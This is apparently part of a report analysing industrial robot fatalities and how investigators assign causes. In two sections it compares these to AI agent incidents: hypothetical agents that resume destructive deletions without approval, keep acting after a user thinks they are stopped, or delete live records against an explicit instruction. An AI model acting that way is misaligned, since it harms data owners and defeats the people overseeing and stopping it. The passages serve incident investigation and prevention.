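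MIFACE was less careful about the worker's motive at first. Its summary described him as "apparently" looking for tools, which a reader could easily take as settled, although the recommendations do not depend on it. In January 2003, MIFACE attached a dated addendum that called the motive "only speculation". It also explained that the standard was voluntary, and that the spot he had climbed to was about 15 feet above the floor with no ladder leading to it. The height helps the employer's case because it makes the climb harder to foresee. MIFACE left the original text in place, so readers can see both what it first wrote and what it later qualified. This is a better way to correct a report than changing it without notice, as happened with the claim about the 1984 fence.

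### What goes into the report

MIFACE fills in a core data form for every work-related death and an interview form when it makes a site visit. Michigan State University's *Michigan Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation* also lists extra forms for particular kinds of death, including one for machines. The published report is a narrative based on this material. The programme's advisory board reviews the report before release, as does the regulator if it investigated the same death.

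A recent report from Kentucky shows the current layout, although it concerns an electrocution and not a robot. KIPRC's *HVAC Technician Fatally Electrocuted at Commercial Job Site* (2026), from the state's injury research centre, has these fields:

- **Case details:** report number and date; date, time and state of the death; type of event; the victim's age, sex and ethnicity; the employer's industry and size.
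- **Summary:** a few sentences on the death, with short lists of contributing factors and recommendations.
- **Narrative:** the events in order, including the rescue.
- **Employer:** its business, written safety programmes and training.
- **Worker:** experience, qualifications and time in the job.
- **Equipment:** maker, model and specifications.
- **Scene and weather:** a description with photographs.
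- **Cause of death:** taken from the death certificate.
- **Contributing factors:** the full list.
- **Recommendations:** each with a discussion of how it applies to the case.
- **References and investigator:** the documents used and who did the work.

Investigators leave out the names of the victim, the witnesses and the employer, as NIOSH requires. For a robot case, they also need the robot's operating mode, its cycle and the position of every guard. The two Michigan reports give these details in their narratives.

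The Kentucky report came out 11 months after the death, and its layout did not prevent a contradiction. It lists the employer's lack of a process for job hazard analysis (going through a task step by step to find its dangers) as a contributing factor, but the employer had told the investigator that its written safety programme covered this. Perhaps the programme existed only on paper, but the investigator did not explain the mismatch. If investigators had been required to record the evidence for each contributing factor on the form, someone would probably have noticed the mismatch before publication.

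## What the investigations found: maintenance, restarts and communication

Three problems recur in the published accounts of robot deaths. Workers reach the robot without stopping it, machines start when people think they are off, and one person doesn't know what another has done. A single death can involve all three.

### Reaching the robot without stopping it

Michigan State University's *Case 135* describes the death of a 46-year-old foreman. A robot moved finished parts from a press to a conveyor, and sensors signalled when a part was ready. The foreman entered the cell to clean the sensors. He did not lock out the robot, and he left the teach pendant outside.

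The plant had a gate with two keys, which was supposed to work like this:

1. The worker takes a key out of the robot's control panel. This puts the robot in manual mode but leaves its power on.
2. The worker turns that key in the gate's lock.
3. Only then can a second key turn and open the gate.
4. To restart the robot, someone returns the first key to the panel and resets the robot from the master control panel.

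In practice, the second key alone opened the gate, so a worker could walk in while the robot was still in automatic mode. The gate also had no interlock. The foreman didn't need a key because he went in at the end of the control panel, where there was no barrier.

The press was open and the robot was in automatic mode. As he cleaned the sensors and handled one of their connectors, the arm moved forward and hit him in the back. It pushed him into the press, with his head against the upper die and his lower body against the lower one.

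The faulty gate is the most obvious defect in this account, but it probably did not contribute to the death, because the worker entered through the gap instead. The gap contributed by letting him skip a step that a working gate would have required, which was switching the robot to manual mode. If the investigators had recorded only "faulty access gate", the plant might have repaired the lock and left the gap open.

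The state regulator cited the employer for failing to protect workers from the robot's movements, and suggested barriers with interlocked gates, which would deal with both defects. It also found no written procedure for entering the cell, no training for the employees authorised to lock out machines, and no periodic inspection of the lockout procedure. For small jobs that keep production going, the regulator would have accepted another safe way of entering the cell instead of lockout. This exception matters because workers may ignore a rule that requires full lockout every time someone wipes a sensor.

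Two of the citations, one for a missing forklift permit and one for not keeping an injury log, had nothing to do with the robot. Someone who treats a list of citations as a list of causes will therefore include things that played no part in the death.

The 1984 die-casting cell had two gaps beside its gate, and other workers have died after going through similar gaps. In June 2020, a dairy worker went through a space between the safety gate and the frame of a palletizer, a machine that loads pallets, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Caught And Killed In Dairy Palletizer Equipment*, which reproduces an OSHA abstract. He was trying to clear a jam or to reposition a gate or sensor. Opening the gate would have stopped the equipment, but he did not open it, and a moving panel crushed him.

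### A technician on a line that kept stopping

The man in Michigan State University's *Case 318* was a 38-year-old technician responsible for one side of a line that assembled car parts. Some robots on the line welded, and others moved parts from one welder to the next or to a buffer rack, which held parts when there was a delay further down the line. The line stopped often. Whenever it did, an alarm sounded and a technician had to deal with the problem. Coworkers said one transfer robot had trouble when its sensors failed to detect a part on the rack.

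The technician was kneeling on the floor, facing that rack, when the robot moved. Its clamp pinned him against a part, and he died at the scene.

Two gates gave access to this robot. The worker appeared to have used one whose opening should have triggered two light curtains and shut down the cells. But when coworkers found him, that gate was closed, its key was in place and the cycle was in automatic. He had not put his own lock on the key. How the gate came to be closed remains unexplained.

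The regulator had previously cited the firm under the same or equivalent rules for missing lockout procedures, training and annual inspections. The repeat citations are good evidence that management had not acted on a warning, but weaker evidence that training would have saved this technician, who handled stoppages for a living and may already have known how to lock out a robot.

The frequency of stoppages may matter more than a worker's training. Locking out takes time, which adds up on a line that stops often. A worker who has cleared the same fault many times without a lock and without injury also has what looks like good evidence that the lock is unnecessary. Two of the plants described below had frequent faults of a familiar kind. The published citations and recommendations in these cases focus on what workers should do when a fault occurs, and none requires or recommends that the employer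 make faults less frequent.

### Switching off only part of a machine

The Nebraska Department of Labor's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999), a FACE report, describes a death at a meat-packing plant involving a machine that was safe where someone was working on it but dangerous a step away. OSHA told the state's investigator about the death the same morning, and the two agencies visited the plant together that day and the next.

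The plant kept boxed meat in a computer-controlled carousel. Conveyors carried boxes to and from the carousel, and a robotic platform weighing about 300 pounds moved up or down to collect each incoming box and insert it. At about 2:30 a.m. on 8 June 1999, a mechanic was repairing an outbound conveyor on the upper level. He had turned off that conveyor at a switch beside it, but had left on the switch for the carousel and platform, which was on the lower level. The procedure posted on the conveyor required him to lock out that switch.

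Two coworkers were watching him, one of them a 23-year-old carousel operator who had worked there for about two months. The operator stepped onto an inbound conveyor below the one under repair, apparently to see better. His foot broke a light beam near the inbound conveyor's end, which signaled that a box had arrived. The platform came down 10 to 15 feet and struck him on the head.

Breaking the beam on this conveyor started a machine, unlike breaking the beam of a light curtain, which stops one. The mechanic's partial shutdown is well established, since the investigator could see where the switches were and read the posted procedure. The operator's reason for stepping on the conveyor is a guess, and the report qualifies it with "apparently". His foot probably set off the sensor. This is also an inference, but a strong one, because the platform did what it was designed to do when something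 broke the beam.

The investigator's first recommendation was to lock out all equipment before maintenance. The company already required this. It taught lockout with a hands-on demonstration and a written test, and it had a policy of dismissing people who broke the rule, which it had enforced. The investigator did not explain why the mechanic broke it anyway. One likely reason is that he would have had to go downstairs to switch off a machine he was not repairing. A single switch on the upper level that cut the power to everything nearby might have helped more than another reminder. The dismissal policy may also have made it harder to find out why he broke the rule, since a mechanic who expects to lose his job has good reason to say little.

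Another recommendation was to keep onlookers away from maintenance work. The last was to put a grate around the platform, with a gate that would cut the platform's power when opened. The company had put up a grate by the time of the report. Unlike the lockout procedure, a grate also protects bystanders who don't know which machines are off.

### A forklift that resumed by itself

The driverless forklifts at a bottling plant in Washington State stopped and sounded an alarm when their sensors detected an obstacle. If a worker then pressed the emergency stop, the forklift stayed where it was until somebody reset it by hand. Otherwise it started moving again as soon as the obstacle was gone, so the manufacturer's manual required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle.

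The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes how one of the alarms went off on 9 December 2015. Shortly afterwards, a worker heard noises over the radio and looked into the warehouse. He saw the 45-year-old dock coordinator, who had worked at the plant for about a year, slumped over a forklift. The forklift started moving again, and the worker ran to it and pressed the emergency stop.

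The investigators believe the coordinator was trying to pull a strip of plastic wrap from under the raised forks. To reach it, he probably bent or knelt in a spot the sensors did not cover. Once the plastic was gone, the sensors detected no obstruction, and the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

The manual establishes how the forklift behaves after an obstacle is removed, but investigators inferred the coordinator's movements from where he was found and from coworkers' statements that strips of plastic often set off the alarms. The programme wrote that investigators "believe" this is what happened, and labelled the whole narrative preliminary, although it came out almost two and a half years after the death.

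The programme recommended training, spot checks and copying the manufacturer's safety requirements into the company's own procedures. A CDC archive holds a version by the Washington State FACE Program with the same report number and date but without the advice about the manufacturer's requirements. Neither version proposes changing the forklift so that it always waits for a manual reset. With that change, a forklift that had stopped for a passer-by would stand idle until someone restarted it. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, reported that the plant bought long-handled tools for cutting the plastic away. These keep workers out from under the forks even if they forget to use the emergency stop.

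### Regina Elsea and Robot 23

The best-documented of these deaths is Regina Elsea's. She was a 20-year-old temporary worker at Ajin USA in Cusseta, Alabama, which made parts for Hyundai and Kia. OSHA obtained a video of the events before her injury. Portside's *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom*, a reprint of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, gives the fullest account.

On 18 June 2016 the line stopped and a computer showed "Stud Fault" on Robot 23, where bolts often got stuck. Elsea's team called maintenance, but nobody came. The team's quota was 420 dashboard frames a shift, but a coworker said the team rarely made more than 350. After several minutes Elsea picked up a tool that looked like a screwdriver and went in to clear the fault. The robot started and crushed her against a dashboard frame. A coworker hit the emergency stop, but Elsea was trapped, and she died the next day.

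The Bloomberg article describes Elsea going into the cell to fix the robot herself. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) says she entered with three coworkers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* says only that several people were in the cell when the robot hit her and that none of them had locked out the machinery.

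The prosecutors also said that in the 15 minutes before the injury, workers went into cells to deal with faults without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, who did not stop them. Supervisors went in without lockout themselves twice, so Elsea was doing what people around her did. Ajin had written lockout procedures but had known for at least two years that its supervisors did not enforce them effectively.

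OSHA also found that Ajin had never given the workers their own locks or trained them to use locks, which Ajin contested. If OSHA was right, the workers needed locks and training, because the stricter supervision that prosecutors emphasised can't do much for workers who have no locks.

The legal proceedings took more than six years. In December 2016, OSHA cited Ajin for 23 violations and two staffing agencies for four, and proposed penalties of more than $2.5 million in all, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman*. In the criminal case, Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout standard that caused a worker's death. It was sentenced on 9 November 2020, according to OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020). Ajin had to pay a fine of $500,000, the legal maximum,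 and $1 million to Elsea's estate. During three years of probation, it also had to follow a safety plan with an outside auditor, weekly inspections and a way for employees to report dangers anonymously.

In February 2023 a judge of the independent commission that reviews OSHA's citations upheld most of them. The published figures do not agree:

| | Violations | Of these, wilful | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
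| OSHA, 2020 | 23 | 19 | – |
| OSHA, 2023 | 51 | 48 | More than $1.3 million upheld |
| Business Insurance, 2023 | 51 | – | $1,072,498 upheld of $2,515,737 proposed |

The last row comes from Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023). The number of violations probably depends on whether a failing counts once or once for every machine or worker it affected. Either way, it doesn't measure how many things went wrong on the day of the accident.

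The guilty plea and the video establish that people went in without lockout and that this was normal at the plant, but not why the robot started. OSHA says that it "restarted abruptly", and the Bloomberg article does not settle what Elsea did to it.

### Did clearing the fault start the machine?

Case 135 and the forklift death suggest a pattern in which the worker removes the cause of a stop and thereby starts the machine. The cleaned-reflector accident in OSHA's robot chapter also fits. If most restarts happened this way, a specific remedy would be to prevent any machine from moving after a fault until someone outside its reach has reset it.

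Two other deaths count against a general rule. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot*, a 1994 record, describes a worker who held the robot's controls while adjusting a machine for a new wheel size. He apparently activated the robot himself as he bent over to check the settings. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces an OSHA abstract about a 63-year-old man who adjusted a sensor in March 2018, then asked the operator to restart the robots so that he could check the repair. He watched two full cycles and went in during the third.

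| Death | What set the machine moving | How well this is known | Did clearing a fault start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel plant, 1994 | The victim's own controls | Inferred ("apparently") | No |
| Nebraska, 1999 | A foot breaking a light beam | Inferred, but fits the sensor's purpose | No |
| Washington, 2015 | Removal of the plastic | Inferred, but fits the manual | Yes |
| Ajin, 2016 | Unknown | Video of events before the injury, no published explanation of the restart | Possibly |
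| Robot cell, March 2018 | A restart the victim had asked for | Stated in OSHA's abstract | No |
| Case 135 | Work on the sensors or a connector | Stated without the evidence behind it | Yes |
| Case 318 | Unknown | Only the state of the gate and controls afterwards | Possibly |

The pattern holds for two of these seven deaths and may hold for two more, but it is only one of several ways a robot comes to move while someone is beside it. The Nebraska case is similar, because the machine there also responded to a person's action as if it were a production signal. The 1994 death more closely resembles an injury that Schoonover and colleagues describe, in which a demolition robot pinned its operator against a wall after he bumped the remote control at his waist against the machine.

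Locking out the whole machine would have prevented most of these deaths, whatever set it moving. The man who died in 2018 couldn't lock out the robots because he needed to watch them run, but he was safe as long as he watched from outside.

### The colleague at the control panel

Even a manual reset can be dangerous if the person who performs it doesn't know that someone is inside the robot's enclosure. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a post on a safety website, describes the death of an 18-year-old on 2 December 2024. At 10:35 a.m. he entered the enclosure to work on a sensor, and the sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. While he was cleaning, a coworker who didn't know anyone was inside reset the machine from the control panel. According to the post's title, the coworker had closed the door.

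The entrance sensors stopped the robot when he entered, but they could not keep it stopped once the door was closed and someone had reset it. A personal lock at the panel would have kept it stopped, and the coworker would have seen from the name on it that he was still at work. The post is worded like an OSHA abstract, but OSHA's list of accidents under the keyword "robot" has no entry later than February 2024, so it can't confirm the details. So it is less certain that the coworker didn't know he was inside than that the switches in Nebraska were in the position reported.

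The same thing may have happened in Case 318. The closed gate has at least three possible explanations: a coworker shut it without seeing the technician on the floor, the technician shut it himself, or he had used the other gate. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a worker who did shut himself in. While troubleshooting a laser in February 2019, he entered a machine and closed the interlocked door behind him. He survived with a ruptured intestine. To choose between the explanations in Case 318, an investigator would need a time-stamped record of the gate and the panel, or a witness.

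In Nebraska, the missing information was which machines still had power. The mechanic knew that he had turned off one conveyor and nothing else. The two men watching may have assumed that the power was off in the whole area, although the investigator did not report what the surviving one believed.

### Getting a trapped worker out

In Case 135, the victim was the only person on the shift who knew the code for the teach pendant, so nobody else could back the robot away from him. A coworker put the robot in manual mode at the control panel, and others blocked the press and cleared the area. Then they waited until someone from another shift who knew the code arrived and moved the arm. The pendants were also awkward to fetch, because they lay on top of the control panel, on the opposite side from the gate, and a worker had to lift one over the barrier and cross the cell.

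Rescuers ran into trouble in most of the other cases where a robot held its victim:

- In Case 318, coworkers had a teach pendant but could not reposition the robot with it. They unbolted the rack from the floor and pulled it away.
- In Nebraska, the mechanic went downstairs to cut the power but could not get the platform to rise. Others tried to lift it by hand. It moved only when someone cycled the main controls, and then the victim fell about 15 feet to a concrete floor.
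- At Ajin, the team leader drove a forklift to the break room and brought back a maintenance man from another part of the plant, who did not know how to release the robot. Elsea was still trapped when the emergency crews arrived. They locked out the power.

In 1984, too, rescuers had to fetch a second teach pendant after struggling with the first. Cutting the power makes a robot safe to approach but does not necessarily free a trapped person, and the people who know how to move the robot may be absent or may be the victims.

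It is harder to say whether the delays caused any deaths. The coroner in Nebraska thought that the victim had most likely died before he fell, and the technician in Case 318 died at the scene. Elsea was conscious while she was trapped and lived until the next day, so a quicker release might have helped her, though none of the agencies claimed that it would have. None of the recommendations or citations in these four cases deals with rescue, perhaps because investigators write recommendations to prevent accidents, and rescue begins only after one has happened.

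### Possible counterparts in AI agents

The comparisons below are inferences about where to look when investigating an agent incident, and evidence from real incidents could show that any of them is useless.

An agent may resume after an error much as the forklift did. Suppose an agent is deleting old customer records when its login expires, and the scaffolding keeps retrying. The next morning an employee renews the login for another purpose, and the deletions continue, although the customer list has changed overnight. An investigator could test for this by checking the activity log to compare when the login was renewed with when the agent next acted, and by finding out whether anyone had approved the restart. Agents often recover from errors without doing harm, so the investigator would also need to know how often the same sequence occurs in ordinary runs. An agent's next step is also harder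 to predict than a forklift's, because the agent may make a new plan after the error, while the forklift resumes a known movement.

An AI agent incident can resemble the Nebraska case when someone stops only part of a system. A user may close the window in which an agent is working and believe it has stopped, while a scheduled task or a second agent that it started keeps running under the same account. An investigator can usefully ask what could still act at that moment and where its controls were. If the user would have had to revoke access on a separate page run by another company, that page corresponds to the switch on the lower level. The comparison is weaker for remedies. Cutting all of an agent's access at once might leave a database half converted, which could be worse than letting the task finish. Cutting the power to a robot also has risks, such as a falling arm, but engineers can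 identify these in advance.

The third comparison is with the coworker who pressed reset. One employee pauses an agent to correct a file it is using, and another assumes the agent has stalled and resumes it. The software equivalent of a personal lock would be a hold that shows who placed it and why, and that only that person can lift. Investigators could check the log for a pause and a restart by different people shortly before the harm. They would have to interview both, because the log records who clicked but not what each person knew.

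Case 135 shows the danger of making such a hold too exclusive. A code on the pendant kept others from freeing the man the robot had trapped. The robot should also have had a lock on it, which would have kept others from starting it. For an agent, this suggests restricting who can resume it, letting many people stop it, and making sure more than one person on duty can undo what it has done.

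## Why inquiries into the same death named different causes

Most of the deaths above have only one detailed account, but Wanda Holbrook's has several. Holbrook, a 57-year-old maintenance technician, had worked for 12 years at Ventra Ionia Main, a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan, according to the trade magazine Food Manufacturing. A robot killed her on 7 July 2015. The state regulator, a university programme, a federal judge and both sides of a lawsuit have since described what happened. They mostly agree on the sequence of events but not on what to blame for her death.

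### The stuck robot and the lowered wall

The fullest account is Judge Hala Jarbou's 2021 opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, from the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan. The opinion decided which parts of the lawsuit could continue, so it gives the course of events that both sides thought most likely rather than trial findings.

The line made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. It had six enclosed zones separated by sliding walls, which were partly lowered during production so that robots could pass parts between zones. A robot in zone 130 placed hitches in two fixtures in zone 140, where other robots welded them. A robot in zone 150 then reached over, lifted out the welded hitches and took them away to cool.

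Each zone had at least one door. A technician who wanted to go in pressed a "request to enter" button and waited for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls around it, while the other zones kept running. The technician then had to put a tagged lock on the open door to keep it from closing, because the zone's robots could not resume automatic operation while the door was open.

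On the day of the accident, a hitch sat crooked in its fixture and the zone 150 robot could not pull it out. The robot faulted while stretched across the lowered wall between zones 140 and 150. The rest probably went like this:

1. Holbrook entered zone 150 through its door, which stopped that zone. The wall between 150 and 140 would normally have risen, but the robot was lying across it.
2. She needed to be in zone 140 to guide the robot free with its teach pendant. The procedure was to leave zone 150, walk to the zone 140 door and press the button there. She climbed over the lowered wall instead.
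3. Because nobody had pressed the zone 140 button, that zone still had power and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down.
4. She moved the stuck robot out of the way. Sensors in zone 140 then seem to have registered an empty fixture, although the fixture still held a hitch. A shift of four millimetres was enough to mislead them.
5. The zone 130 robot brought in a new hitch and crushed her head against the old one. The robots in zone 140 then tried to weld the new part.

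The fault that brought Holbrook into the line also held down the wall that would have kept her out of the next zone, so the safeguard failed just when a technician had a reason to cross it.

### What each inquiry blamed

The state regulator issued one citation, which it classed as serious, and proposed a fine of $7,000. Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a summary from the state's FACE programme, reproduces the citation's text. The rule requires that procedures for controlling hazardous energy be "developed, documented and utilized", and the employer broke it because lockout "was not utilized" when an employee went in to make minor adjustments. State inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*.

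The FACE summary describes Holbrook stepping over the lowered wall and notes that nobody had locked out the robots on either side. It makes no recommendations, and it mentions neither the sensors nor a change made to the line's program within hours of her death. Opening a door had stopped one zone, but after the change it stopped at least zones 130, 140 and 150 together. Jarbou could not tell from the revised diagram whether the change covered every zone.

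Whoever rewrote the program evidently thought the zone-by-zone shutdown was worth fixing. They had only a few hours to learn what had happened, so the change may have been a precaution rather than a judgement about the cause. Still, the change came about six months before the fine and six years before the opinion.

Holbrook's husband, William, sued companies that had supplied the robots, ordered the line or built it. In *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*, Khoury describes the argument that the robot should not have been able to reach her, and that the fact that it did proved a design defect. Prodomax, the Canadian company that designed and built the line, answered that she had misused it.

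The legal news service Law360's coverage of *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* referred to a "faulty robot", which is misleading if Jarbou's reconstruction is right. In that reconstruction, Holbrook was trying to free a robot that had faulted when a different robot, carrying out its program in response to a false signal, killed her.

### Where the accounts conflict

The two detailed accounts differ on what the neighbouring robots do when someone enters a zone correctly. According to Jarbou's opinion, the other zones keep operating, but their robots cannot enter the occupied one. According to the FACE summary, the neighbouring robots have power but are "non-functioning". Both descriptions could be partly right, since a robot that can neither deliver nor collect a part soon becomes idle.

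This difference affects how reckless the climb looks. The FACE summary describes the procedure for work in the middle zone. If technicians believed that the same thing happened whichever door they opened, Holbrook might have expected stopping zone 150 to stop the robots in zone 140 too. She would have been wrong about the zone she was climbing into, and she might not have thought about zone 130, because it was two zones away from the door she had used. This is speculation, but an investigator could have tested it by asking her colleagues what they thought the green light meant.

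The accounts also differ on where the stuck robot was when the other one arrived. According to the FACE summary, the program was supposed to keep the robots from zones 130 and 150 from being in zone 140 at the same time, but the zone 150 robot was still there when the other robot entered. If so, a safeguard in the program failed. Jarbou wrote that Holbrook had already moved the stuck robot "out of the way". If that means it had left zone 140, the safeguard may have worked as intended, and Holbrook removed the last thing keeping the other robot out when she freed the stuck one. A time-stamped record of the sensors and robot positions could show where the stuck robot was, but neither account mentions one.

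### Would she have lived without it?

The but-for test is a way of checking whether something was a cause: remove it from the story, leave everything else alone, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. It is stricter than the definition of a contributing factor, which only has to make the harm likelier or worse. Applied to Holbrook's death, it gives these answers:

| Change to the story | Would she have lived? | Reason |
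|---|---|---|
| She enters zone 140 through its door | Almost certainly | The zone stops and the wall towards zone 130 rises |
| She locks the zone 150 door but still climbs | No | That lock has no effect on zone 130 |
| One open door stops all three zones | Almost certainly | The zone 130 robot stands still while the zone 150 door is open |
| The sensors still detect the old hitch | Probably | The robot brings a part only to a fixture that seems empty |
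| The wall rises despite the stuck robot | Probably | She would have had to find another way across |
| The hitch sits straight | Yes, that day | She has no fault to clear |

Five of the six changes would have saved her, or probably would have. Each of the five matches a different cause, so the regulator, the widower and the builder could each name a real cause, but none of them could show that it was the only one.

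The answer about the sensors is weaker than the others because nobody knows for certain that they gave a false reading. Jarbou introduces that part of the sequence with "it appears".

The citation states only that nobody used lockout, so a plant manager who read it could respond by buying more locks and training technicians to use them. But a technician who locked the zone 150 door and then climbed the wall into zone 140 would die in the same way. Holbrook needed to enter zone 140 through its own door. Opening that door would have stopped the zone even before she fitted a lock.

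A well-known weakness of the but-for test is that it counts too many things as causes. Without Ford's order for trailer hitches there would have been no line and no death, but nobody learns anything about safety from that. To choose among these causes, an investigator has to ask what else each change would prevent. Better sensors would have kept the zone 130 robot out, but Holbrook would still have been standing about a foot from two robots in a zone with power. The new program stops those robots too, and it also protects a technician who crosses the wall for a different reason.

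### Why an inquiry into rule-breaking stops at the worker's act

The regulator cited the employer, not Holbrook, but used her actions to prove the employer's breach. The plant had a written lockout procedure, so the issue was whether employees used it. Showing that one employee had not was enough for the citation. The inspectors did not have to establish why she climbed, how often other technicians did the same, or whether the wall made it easy.

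A written procedure also makes it easy to fault a worker, because an inspector can compare what she did with what the document required. No equivalent document existed for the person who chose the zone-by-zone shutdown. The regulator cited no breach in the program's design, probably because no rule prohibited that design.

The citation lists "proper placement or pick-up of parts" among the minor adjustments that took employees into the robot sections, and Holbrook went in to clear that kind of fault. An investigator focused on prevention would have followed this clue, because if technicians regularly had to deal with misplaced parts, many of them had probably faced the same choice at that wall.

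Lawsuits, by contrast, tend to overlook the employer's conduct. William Holbrook did not sue Ventra Ionia, probably because workers' compensation law shields employers from most such claims, as it had shielded Ford after Robert Williams's death. His lawyers therefore had good reason to examine the design, but much less to examine what supervisors at the plant tolerated.

Assigning blame and preventing deaths also require different treatment of the new program. For prevention, a repair within hours is excellent evidence that a safer arrangement was possible. Courts, however, often refuse to treat a later repair as proof of fault, so that companies are not afraid to make one. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Subsequent remedial measures* (2026) gives the usual rule that such evidence is "not admissible to prove negligence", though a court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing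 that a precaution was feasible if the parties dispute it. Michigan's federal courts follow a similar federal rule. An investigator who applied the courts' rule when trying to prevent another death would ignore one of the most useful facts in the case.

But the lawsuit, which sought to assign blame, also produced the best evidence. In 2017 the widower's lawyers could say only that Holbrook had been in "either section 140 or 150", according to the complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News. By 2021, witnesses had described the sensors, the walls and the program under oath. FACE, which relies on consent, published none of the details about the sensors.

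### Foreseeable misuse

Under Michigan law, a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by misuse of its product "unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable". Jarbou first held that this law covered the line's program, because the program was either a product itself or part of the design of one. Alexander (2021), a lawyer writing on a product-liability blog, thought this was the first decision to treat software as a product under a state's product liability law. The ruling ended William Holbrook's separate negligence claim and limited the damages he could recover.

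He accepted that his wife had misused the line, so the dispute was over whether Prodomax could have expected it. The company's own engineering manager testified that even a lowered wall was meant to keep people from crossing between zones. In zone 150, a raised platform stood directly in front of the wall, and the top of the wall was only 37 inches above the platform. Jarbou concluded that the misuse was foreseeable because Prodomax had foreseen it.

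Prodomax argued that it had intended workers to follow the procedures. Jarbou replied that most manufacturers intend their products to be used safely but can still foresee unsafe use. The company also said that it had received no reports of people climbing the walls, and that nobody could have expected Holbrook to do something so dangerous. Jarbou rejected both points on the basis of the walls themselves.

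This reasoning is uncomfortable because a builder that puts up a barrier gives a court evidence that it foresaw the danger, while one that never thought about the danger leaves no such evidence. But ignorance isn't a safe defence, since the law also covers misuse that a manufacturer should have known about. Foreseeing a misuse removes one defence but does not by itself make a company liable.

Lastly, Prodomax argued that it is "utterly impossible" to design safety devices that a determined user can't defeat. Jarbou accepted that this might be true, but said it belonged to a different defence, which covers dangers that a maker can't remove without spoiling the product. Her example was a chainsaw, which might be of little use if it were designed so that nobody could misuse it.

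Prodomax's argument is hard to deny as a general claim, since a determined technician could probably find a way past the new program. But stepping over a low wall to reach a stuck robot does not take much determination, and Holbrook had used the door and stopped the robot in zone 150 before she did it. The new program would have let her climb the wall and survive, so a designer does not have to make an act impossible to keep it from being fatal.

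It also stops production in more places every time someone opens a door. On a line with frequent faults, that could give workers a new reason to avoid the doors. Prodomax might have been able to argue that the lost production would be too expensive, but the opinion gives no figures for it.

### The worker's conduct as a cause

Holbrook's decision is still relevant. Alexander stresses that she "undisputedly failed to follow in-place safety policies", and the but-for test supports giving that failure weight. She was an experienced technician, and the safe route existed. An inquiry that left out her choice to avoid seeming to blame her would be inaccurate, and it might miss a useful remedy, such as checking whether technicians used the right door.

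"She did not follow the procedure" describes Holbrook's choice without explaining it. Jarbou wrote that her reasons were unknown. They may have involved habit, the distance to the other door, or a mistaken belief about which robots had stopped. The teach pendant was on a wire, and neither account addresses whether the wire was long enough for her to take the pendant through the zone 140 door. If it wasn't, she could not have followed the procedure for this fault, and more training would not have helped.

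The first NIOSH team to investigate a robot death also put the victim's behaviour first, so even a prevention programme can end its inquiry too early. It is better to record the victim's act as a finding and then ask what made it likely and what made it fatal. For Holbrook, that means examining the stuck robot and the low wall to answer the first question, and the program and the sensors to answer the second.

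### An unfinished lawsuit

The September 2021 opinion ended the claims Holbrook's husband had brought against Flex-N-Gate, the affiliate of her employer that had ordered the line. One robot maker had left the case in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, and the two sides had agreed to drop another in June 2021. Four product liability claims against Prodomax remained, and Jarbou allowed them to continue without deciding whether the design was defective.

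Jarbou's next opinion, also titled *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021) and dated 6 October, dealt with whether Prodomax had to pay Flex-N-Gate's legal bills. That depended on whether a 2013 price quotation counted as a formal offer, which she left to a jury. Prodomax had also relied on an exception for injuries that resulted from Flex-N-Gate's own design specifications. The exception raises the question of whether the builder or the customer chose the zone-by-zone shutdown, which matters for prevention, but she could rule without answering it.

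No later ruling, verdict or settlement has come to light, so it is unclear how the lawsuit ended.

### When a model disobeys or a user misuses it

One inference from this case is that an inquiry into an AI agent incident should treat "the model disobeyed" and "the user misused it" as starting points. Suppose an employee tells an agent to clean up a test database and never to touch the live one, and the agent deletes live records. The records would have survived if the agent had obeyed, but also if its account had lacked permission to delete them. An investigator should find out why the account had that permission, and whether the instruction was still among the model's inputs when the agent acted.

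The instruction also resembles the lowered wall, because whoever wrote it foresaw the deletion, but it was a weak barrier. The same reasoning applies to users. If an agent asks for approval every few seconds, its developer can expect people to start approving without reading, and calling this misuse explains little.

The comparison has limits, because a developer can retrain a model and thousands of customers may be using the same one, so its failure to follow instructions may be the most important thing to fix. Some users are also attackers who keep looking for a way around each new safeguard, and they fit Prodomax's description of a determined user far better than Holbrook did.

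## Sorting causes into categories

Wanda Holbrook's death had at least five causes, but her case alone can't show which of them also kill people elsewhere. To find out, someone has to sort the causes of many deaths into categories, which a causal taxonomy provides, and count how often each category appears. For example, the low wall in Ionia and the gap beside a gate in another plant could both be counted as barriers that workers can get past.

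Researchers call assigning cases to categories "coding". The coder follows a codebook, which defines each category and has rules for cases that fit two. The categories can come from an existing theory, or from reading the cases and grouping whatever recurs. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* combined both methods on employers' severe injury reports. Coding reduces a narrative to a few labels, so the choice of categories limits what a later reader can find out.

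### What the US injury codes record

The 41 deaths Layne studied were coded with the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS). CDC's *About OIICS* describes four sets of codes. The nature and part-of-body codes describe the injury, and the event and source codes describe the circumstances.

Holbrook's death would probably be classified as a crushing injury to the head, with assembly machinery as the source and "caught in running equipment or machinery during maintenance, cleaning" as the event. These categories are accurate, but they would fit equally well if she had used the right door and the interlock had failed.

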